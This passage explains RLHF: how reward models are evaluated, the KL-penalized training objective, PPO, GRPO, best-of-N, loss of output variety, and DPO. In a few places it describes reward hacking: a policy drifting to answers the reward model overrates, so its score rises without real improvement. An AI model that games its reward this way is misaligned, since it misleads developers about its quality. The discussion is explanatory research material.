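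The limit on accuracy also depends on what counts as the right answer. If a developer tests the reward model against the majority of many raters instead of one, the raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out and accuracy can approach 100%. Discarding disputed pairs has a similar effect. Accuracy figures from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), most of the models score around 90% on pairs from a benchmark built on mostly objective errors, between 70% and 80% on NVIDIA's human comparisons, and between 60% and 70% on another set of human preferences. Some of that drop must come from harder judgments and some from noisier labels.

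High agreement does not show that raters are right, either, since they may all make the same mistake, as with the robot hand in front of the camera. In the InstructGPT project, raters who had not gone through OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than those who had. They may have judged easier pairs, but the result still shows that agreement is a poor measure of skill.

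### Tests before training the policy

The simplest test is to keep some comparisons out of training and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. All comparisons for the same prompt, and preferably all prompts from the same source, have to stay on one side of the split, since otherwise the reward model may do well by recognizing material it has trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer. The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish between reward models. With 1,000 independent comparisons and an accuracy of 72%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two models means little.

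Developers can also check whether the reward model's predicted probabilities are well calibrated. If they are, raters prefer the higher-scoring response in about 80% of the pairs where the model predicts an 80% chance that they will. A model can have good accuracy and still be poorly calibrated because its score differences are too large or too small.

A second test measures how well the reward model predicts the preferences of raters outside the training group. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, held each one out of training in turn, and found that accuracy was slightly lower on the held-out raters. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test could not reveal a bias that they shared.

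Held-out comparisons usually contain the same kind of answers as the training data, while reinforcement learning keeps producing different ones. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the training data can cover only a tiny fraction of them. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model has to extrapolate further. Even a small change of wording gives the reward model a new sequence, which may be one reason scores can shift when an answer is rephrased.

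An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a reward model's accuracy can differ between a public dataset and the policy's own answers. An existing reward model served as the gold reward, so the researchers could label any pair of answers without asking people. A new reward model trained on a public dataset of answers from other sources ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. Part of this gap probably arises because two answers from one policy tend to be closer in quality. Another reward model, trained only on the policy's answers, ranked 66.0% of the policy's pairs and 63.0% of the public pairs correctly. A developer who compared the two models only on the public dataset would have chosen the first, which was less accurate on the answers it would have to score.

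Developers can measure the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's answers only by collecting new comparisons. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that this makes it impractical to calculate the Bradley-Terry loss on those answers throughout training. As a cheaper compromise, developers can collect a small batch of comparisons before training and another after the policy has changed noticeably.

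The last test, best-of-N, comes closest to actual use without training a policy. The policy writes N answers to each prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Judges then compare the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same policy, or compare both with answers from another model. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) took the second approach, comparing both sets of answers to 553 new instructions with an OpenAI model's answers. Human judges made the comparisons in one evaluation and ChatGPT in another. The difference between the two sets' win rates shows how much selection by the reward model helped.

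Best-of-N can reveal errors that barely lower ordinary accuracy. For example, a reward model might rank all sensible answers correctly but give its highest score to a kind of nonsense that makes up 1% of the policy's answers. About 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so accuracy is still about 98%. But with 16 answers per prompt, the top-scoring answer is nonsense on about 15% of prompts, and with 100 answers, on about 63%. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring answers, so this kind of error matters most.

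### Public benchmarks

Developers can compare existing reward models on public benchmarks. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), has 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. Scores soon became too high to separate the best models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.1, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

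Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that users had typed into chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Each prompt outside the "ties" category has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model has to give the right answer the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in the researchers' published results.

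| Category | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them subtle | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Incorrect result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Mishandles a request that may be harmful | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Off-topic or unresponsive | 98.4 |
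| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, beside several correct answers | 81.2 |

The average is 84.1. The ties category covers requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", for which red and green are both correct. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This is one of the few tests of whether a reward model arbitrarily prefers some equally good answers to others. Such preferences would make a policy repetitive.

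The older Skywork model fell from 93.1 on the first benchmark to 73.1 on the second. Some of that drop comes from the format, because the model has to pick the right answer from four instead of two. A reward model that picked the right answer from a pair 90% of the time would pick it from four only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. Several recent language models exceeded 90% when Lai and colleagues tested them on RewardBench 2, but they were tested in pairs, so those figures are not comparable with the 84.1.

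Conventional reward models have improved slowly on RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still listed the 84.1 from 2025 as the best result among the conventional reward models it compared. Scores on other benchmarks are closer to the maximum. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors and to style, a later version of the same Skywork model averages 96.0, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). This version, trained on 40 million pairs, scores 93.5 on the benchmark's hardest pairs, while an older Skywork model of the same size scores 49.3, about the same as guessing.

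These benchmarks test for objective faults rather than subjective quality, a limitation that is particularly important for unverifiable tasks. Malik and colleagues chose questions with objectively right and wrong answers for RewardBench 2 because human preferences are subjective. Its bad answers are false, off-topic, unsafe or in breach of an instruction. None of its categories tests whether a reward model scores a funny joke above a dull one when both are on topic. A score of 98.4 for focus shows that a reward model can detect when a story is off-topic, which is necessary but far from sufficient for judging the story's quality.

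Newer benchmarks come closer to testing reward models on tasks that cannot be checked automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark for long answers that tests whether a reward model is sensitive to an answer's length and to the position of an error within it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of answers that are similar in overall quality but differ in how well they suit a particular user. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers the long reports that AI research assistants write, which have no gold standard. It notes that most evaluations of these reports use language models as judges, though it is unclear how well current reward models can assess such reports.

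### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

A benchmark saves time only if reward models that score well on it also produce good policies. The evidence that they do is fairly good for best-of-N sampling and weak for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N gains on code and mathematics. However, most of the questions in these studies have checkable answers. Only one of the seven benchmarks used by Malik and colleagues tests general answer quality, and the others include mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation could be much lower for creative writing.

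The same team used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but above a moderate score on RewardBench 2, a better score brought little or no improvement. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 average of a policy trained directly on comparisons.

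The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, even some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. They found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly related to the results of reinforcement learning.

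*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already compared benchmark scores with the results of training. It found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Perhaps developers had begun to tune their models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues also see a sign of this, because scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less well for other developers' models than for their own.

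Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models that write out their judgments. The reward models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed. On all three benchmarks, the reward model used in the collapsed run had more often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as the answer's formatting. This is only one pair of reward models, but it shows that training results can differ greatly even when accuracy is nearly equal.

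The newest benchmarks have not solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two older datasets adapted for personalization did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But these values appear to come from ranking only about six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

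### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

One reason accuracy predicts training results poorly is that it depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The policy learns from differences between its answers' scores, so if the scores are almost the same, each update is tiny.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between the score of one of the policy's answers and the mean score of its answers to the same prompt:

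variance = average of (r(x, y) − mean score for x)²

Suppose a policy writes each of four jokes with equal probability, and two reward models score them from 0 to 1. The narrow model scores all four near 0.5, because it gives low scores only to gibberish and high scores only to jokes as good as a professional comedian's, and the policy writes neither. The wide model spreads the scores out but ranks the best two jokes in the wrong order.

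| Joke | True quality | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.1 |

The narrow model orders all six pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 100%, and the wide model orders five correctly, for 83%. But the wide model's variance is 0.125, which is 250 times the narrow model's 0.0005.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per joke, and an update changes it by the joke's probability times its score minus the mean score. With the narrow model, joke A's number rises by 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, and its probability rises from 25% to 25.2%. With the wide model, the number rises by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the probability rises to 26.8%. One update raises the average true quality of the policy's jokes from 0.5 to 0.502 with the narrow model and from 0.5 to 0.535 with the wide one, a gain about 15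 times as large.

The advantage is temporary. With enough updates, the wide model would lead the policy to write only joke B, which has a quality of 0.8, and the narrow model would eventually lead it to joke A. A reward model's accuracy limits how good the policy can become, and its variance affects how quickly the policy improves. Developers normally stop after a few passes over the prompts, so the speed of improvement can determine which reward model produces the better policy.

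Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for any reward model, however accurate, and for the true reward itself. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in that proof gives a very high score to one good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, as in the joke example.

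In their experiments, they trained an ordinary language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy, using the scores of several reward models, all adjusted to the same scale so that none had an advantage from larger numbers. One was a version of the gold reward that kept every answer in the right order but moved the scores closer together. Its accuracy was 100% and its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five reward models learned from comparisons. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on the less accurate models. For the first few passes, some learned reward models worked better than the original gold reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the true quality leveled off earlier under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

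After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The calculation covered only a handful of reward models, so it was strongly affected by one that the researchers had deliberately included, which was perfectly accurate but had low variance. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that accuracy does harm. The gold reward also came from a network, so the experiment shows how policies learn from scores, but not how people would have judged the results.

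High variance does not guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well, either. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The one with the highest variance raised its own score the most for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. Which reward model worked best differed from one policy to another. A model that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger policy writes, so no ranking of reward models can hold for all policies. This may also help explain why Malik and colleagues found that a reward model has to suit its policy, although they did not test that explanation.

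Developers can measure reward variance before training by having the policy write several answers to each prompt and scoring them with the reward model. Unlike measuring accuracy on the same answers, this requires no human judgments. Both figures change as the policy learns.

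## Training the language model against the reward model

Once the reward model has passed its tests, reinforcement learning can begin. The training objective rewards high scores from the reward model but penalizes distance from the reference policy, because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those that raters compared.

### The objective

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

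J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over the answers y that π writes, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The KL divergence in the second term is also an average over π's own answers:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The KL divergence between the policy π and the reference policy π_ref is 0 when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favors answers that π_ref rarely produces. An answer that is ten times as probable under π as under π_ref contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes.

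The number β sets the penalty for each nat of distance from the starting model. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further away is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1. A suitable value depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

If β is too small, the policy can drift to answers that the reward model overrates, so its score rises without the answers improving. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists two other problems that the penalty should reduce: drift into unnatural language and loss of the model's earlier abilities. If β is too large, the policy hardly changes. In mathematics experiments in *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but led to much lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language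 Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable but can hold back a weak one. Both papers study tasks with checkable answers, so their results are better evidence of the penalty's drawbacks than of its protection against a faulty reward model.

### The ideal solution

For a single prompt, calculus gives the best policy exactly. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out the steps. Leaving out x, the objective is

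J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where Σ means the sum over all possible answers. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), in which λ is a constant to be found later. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β + (λ/β − 1)

The last bracket is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns it into a constant factor, which has to make the probabilities add up to 1:

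π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

So each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward), β = 1 | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
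| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The average reward starts at 0.70. It rises to 1.35 with β = 1, at a KL divergence of 0.32 nats, and to 1.76 with β = 0.5, at 0.92 nats. With β = 10, the probability of answer C would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. With β = 0.1, it would exceed 99.99%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this solution is unique and that it gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can give. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers, but this guarantee is weak in practice because the probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, answer A has a probability of about 5 in a billion.

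The ratio between two answers' probabilities shows what β does to a preference:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The multiplier depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it does not matter if the reward model scores all answers to one prompt higher than answers to another. At β = 1, the multiplier equals the odds, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a rater prefers A to B. If 73% of raters prefer A, the scores differ by about 1, and training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the same preference multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the policy practically stops writing B, even though 27% of raters prefer it.

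Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum covers every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution through samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) derives a result that, in the notation used here, reads

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is fixed, so every increase in the objective brings the policy closer to the ideal one.

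### One training step

A step begins with the policy writing a batch of answers and the reward model scoring each one. Training software cannot follow the slope of the score back into the policy, because drawing a token is a discrete choice that has no slope. Policy-gradient methods get around this by adjusting the probabilities of the answers that the policy happened to write:

change in weights ∝ average of (r(x, y) − b) × slope of log π(y | x)

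Here b is the baseline, an estimate of the score the policy normally gets on this prompt. The difference r − b is the advantage. If a pelican joke scores 1.4 and the baseline is 0.9, its advantage is +0.5 and the update makes it more probable. A joke that scores 0.6 has an advantage of −0.3 and becomes less probable. Without the baseline, the update would push up the probability of both jokes, with a stronger push for the higher-scoring one. Over very many samples the result would be the same, since probabilities must add up to 1, but individual updates would be much noisier.

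The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. In the simplest version, a single advantage therefore pushes the probability of every token in a joke in the same direction, even the tokens of a weak opening before a good punchline. It takes many jokes to distinguish the tokens that raise scores from those that happened to be nearby.

Developers often make several updates from one batch. In a mathematics experiment, *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 256 prompts with eight answers each, makes four updates and then has the policy write new answers, for 1,000 rounds. By the fourth update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. To keep it from moving too far on old data, the training objective compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote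 it. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A the advantage, the objective for the token is

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. That experiment sets ε to 0.2. For a token with an old probability of 0.10, raising the probability above 0.12 then does not improve the objective further if the advantage is positive, nor does lowering it below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. Updates to other tokens can still push the probability past these limits.

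Clipping restricts how far the policy moves in each round, but it does not keep the policy near the reference policy over many rounds. If a token's probability grew by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten rounds, it would rise from 1% to about 6%. The KL penalty restricts the policy's total distance from the fixed reference policy.

### PPO and GRPO

The two best-known methods both clip updates but differ in how they choose the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles text and images, gives the full formula for the advantage. It adds up the changes in the critic's prediction from one token to the next, with two settings that can discount later changes. StepFun, an AI company, sets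 both to 1, so that the intermediate predictions cancel. For a single reward R at the end of the answer, this leaves

advantage of token t = R − V(text before token t)

where V is the critic's prediction. Suppose that the critic predicts 0.9 from the prompt alone and 0.5 after a weak opening, and that the finished joke scores 1.4. The first token has an advantage of 0.5 and the first token of the punchline has 0.9, so the punchline gets more of the credit. This helps only if the critic's predictions are good, and the critic takes up memory. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), for example, it starts from the same base model as the policy.

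Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's mean score is the baseline. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives the formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

A_i = (r_i − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The four jokes that the narrow and wide reward models scored earlier make a convenient group:

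| Joke | Narrow model's score | Advantage | Wide model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| B | 0.51 | +0.45 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| C | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| D | 0.47 | −1.34 | 0.1 | −1.13 |

Both means are 0.5, and the standard deviations are 0.022 and 0.354. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the two models' advantages about the same size, even though the wide model's scores are much further apart. In this example, GRPO keeps the language model from learning more slowly with the narrow model. But the division magnifies noise. If four jokes are equally good and the reward model's scores differ by a few thousandths for arbitrary reasons, the update is as large as if one joke were brilliant and another dreadful. The advantages are also purely relative, so the best of four dull jokes becomes more probable.

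PPO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, token by token, while GRPO adds it to the training loss. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence gives updates that do not follow the slope of the true penalty on average. Subtracting a simple estimate from the reward does follow that slope. When they trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, this method produced better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. GRPO's version trained stably, but two other combinations of estimate and placement became unstable or collapsed. One of these, the simple estimate added to the loss, has an average effect of zero whatever the value of β. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be restraining their policies very differently.

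### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers can use best-of-N sampling to answer users as well as to test reward models, and it leaves the policy unchanged. With the three answers above and N = 4, the user gets answer C whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. That is close to the 53% from ideal training at β = 1.

The usual formula for how far this selection moves the answers from the reference policy is

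KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

We can derive the formula by ranking all possible answers by score and letting u be the share that score below a given answer. For a single sampled answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, the probability density at u is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. The logarithm of this density is log N + (N − 1) × log u, and the KL divergence is its average over the winning answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. At N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

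The derivation assumes that the policy practically never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, such as yes and no, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is very accurate for long answers. When no answer has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound limits the error at N = 16 to less than 0.0005 nats.

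When the reward model is used to select the best of N answers, the selected answer beats another ordinary answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% at N = 16. The ordinary answer wins only if it is the best of all N + 1, which has a chance of 1/(N + 1). This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, so raters may see a much smaller improvement.

Best-of-N works well for such a simple method. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which it compared well with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, at the same KL divergence. Its drawback is that every user request needs extra computation, about sixteen times as much for sixteen answers as for one, whereas reinforcement learning needs its extra computation only once, during training. Returns also diminish, because going from 16 to 64 answers quadruples the computation but raises the KL divergence only from 1.84 to 3.17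 nats. To avoid the extra computation on each request, developers can train the policy to imitate the selected answers, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models.

### Learned rewards and automatic checks in the same model

Current language models have to both solve equations and write jokes, so developers need to combine automatic checks with learned rewards. StepFun describes two ways to do this in technical reports from 2026.

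For Step 3.5 Flash, the company first used reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, code and human preference. It then trained one general model on the experts' answers and continued training that model with reinforcement learning. For prompts without a checkable answer, the reward model compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better. This probability is the reward, so it lies between 0 and 1, the same range as a pass-or-fail check. Fixed rules also reduce the reward for long answers and set it to zero for answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or the wrong language.

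*Step 3.5 Flash* reports many of its training settings. Each round of generation uses 256 reasoning prompts with 16 answers each and 512 preference prompts with 8 answers each, for 4,096 answers of each kind. Tool-use tasks add 128 prompts with 8 answers each. The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic. Instead of clipping, training ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the software that trains the model and the software that generates the answers. It also discards answers for which the average ratio of these two probabilities falls outside 0.996 to 1.001.

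StepFun gives the KL penalty a coefficient of 0.001 in the final stage. If this coefficient works like β in the ideal solution, a 0.01 advantage in win probability would eventually multiply an answer's probability relative to another's by 22,000. The penalty must therefore do little to restrain the policy, and small updates and a limited number of rounds probably do more.

For STEP3-VL-10B, StepFun used the two kinds of reward in separate stages. Each of the first 600 rounds used 512 checkable prompts with 16 answers per prompt, for a total of about 4.9 million answers. Each of the next 300 rounds used 512 prompts chosen because they had no definite answer, with 8 answers per prompt, for a total of about 1.2 million. A further 500 rounds trained the model to combine several lines of reasoning, again with automatic checks. StepFun says it wanted to establish reasoning ability before aligning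 the model with subjective preferences. The two reports describe different models, so they do not show which arrangement works better.

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, did not use learned rewards in its main reinforcement learning runs. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the models learned preferences in an earlier stage, by training directly on comparisons without a reward model. Reinforcement learning then used automatic checks and no KL penalty. Dropping the penalty is less risky with a checker, because a correct answer remains correct however far the policy moves from the starting model.

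### Loss of variety

A user who asks for five jokes about pelicans wants five different jokes, but trained models tend to repeat themselves. The objective encourages this because a policy gets the highest average reward by always writing the highest-scoring joke. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so.

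The form of the penalty also contributes. It is averaged over the trained policy's answers, so it increases little when the policy drops an answer entirely. In the three-answer example, the penalty for always answering C is only log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. If the average were taken over the reference policy's answers instead, the penalty for dropping A and B would be infinite. In experiments on tasks with checkable answers, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual penalty led to a single style of solution, while this reversed penalty led to several.

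Researchers disagree about how repetitive current models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that even models from different developers gave closely similar answers. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers reportedly fell into two groups, describing time as a river or as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%; some answers contained several metaphors. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics tested.

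Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they object to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. The paper counted two answers as similar if a numerical measure of shared meaning exceeded a threshold, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded it. Answers to the same prompt exceeded it two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some repetition remains. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and they might also choose the river most of the time.

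Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning at each stage of training for two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Training stage | Reasoning version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
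| Training directly on comparisons | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

When developers applied the same kind of reinforcement learning directly to the base model, 93% of the variety remained. On creative writing, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the fully trained versions. But a language model acting as judge chose the fully trained versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, but the judge chose their stories only about half the time, since none of their rewards were for storytelling.

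Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the similarity was present after supervised fine-tuning, in both Olmo 3 and another open model family, Tülu 3. They trace it further back, to the base model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a base model on about 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model did not learn to use the sandwich and wrote about a river in 48% of its responses. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor like this one to learn it.

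These results do not rule out that RLHF reduces variety, because neither Olmo 3 nor Tülu 3 used reinforcement learning against a learned reward model in the stages that the two teams measured. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites older but more direct evidence from a study of summarization, in which RLHF with PPO reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. Training the same model once with a reward model and once with a checker would separate the two effects better.

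Researchers also disagree about whether users can recover the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used are not enough, but they tested only suppressing the model's written reasoning before its answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Developers have their own reason to preserve variety, since both GRPO and best-of-N depend on differences between answers.

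## What the reward model adds over training on the comparisons directly

In tests by universities, companies and open-source developers, training a policy through a reward model has usually produced better policies than training directly on raters' comparisons. Yet the reward model learns about raters' preferences only from those comparisons, and no new human judgments are added when it scores the policy's new answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, relate this to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing data can lose information but cannot add any. By this reasoning, training directly on the comparisons should work at least as well, and it would be much simpler.

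Collecting new comparisons during training would add information, so the question is why a reward model would help when the set of comparisons is fixed. It may help because judging answers is easier than writing them, for networks as well as for people.

### Direct preference optimization

The best-known way to do without a reward model is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning objective:

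π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is the best one:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the earlier example, the three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the ideal policy changed their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03 here, to each gives back the original rewards.

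For a language model nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both. It therefore cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss for a comparison in which the rater chose y_w over y_l:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

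This is the loss for training a reward model, with the score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the policy's implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any set of Bradley-Terry scores, except for a constant for each prompt that makes no difference.

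At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and a few updates double the probability of the preferred joke in a pair and halve that of the rejected one, their implicit rewards become about 0.07 and −0.07. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 53%, and the loss is 0.63.

If p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, an update changes the weights in the direction

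β × (1 − p) × (slope of log π(y_w | x) − slope of log π(y_l | x))

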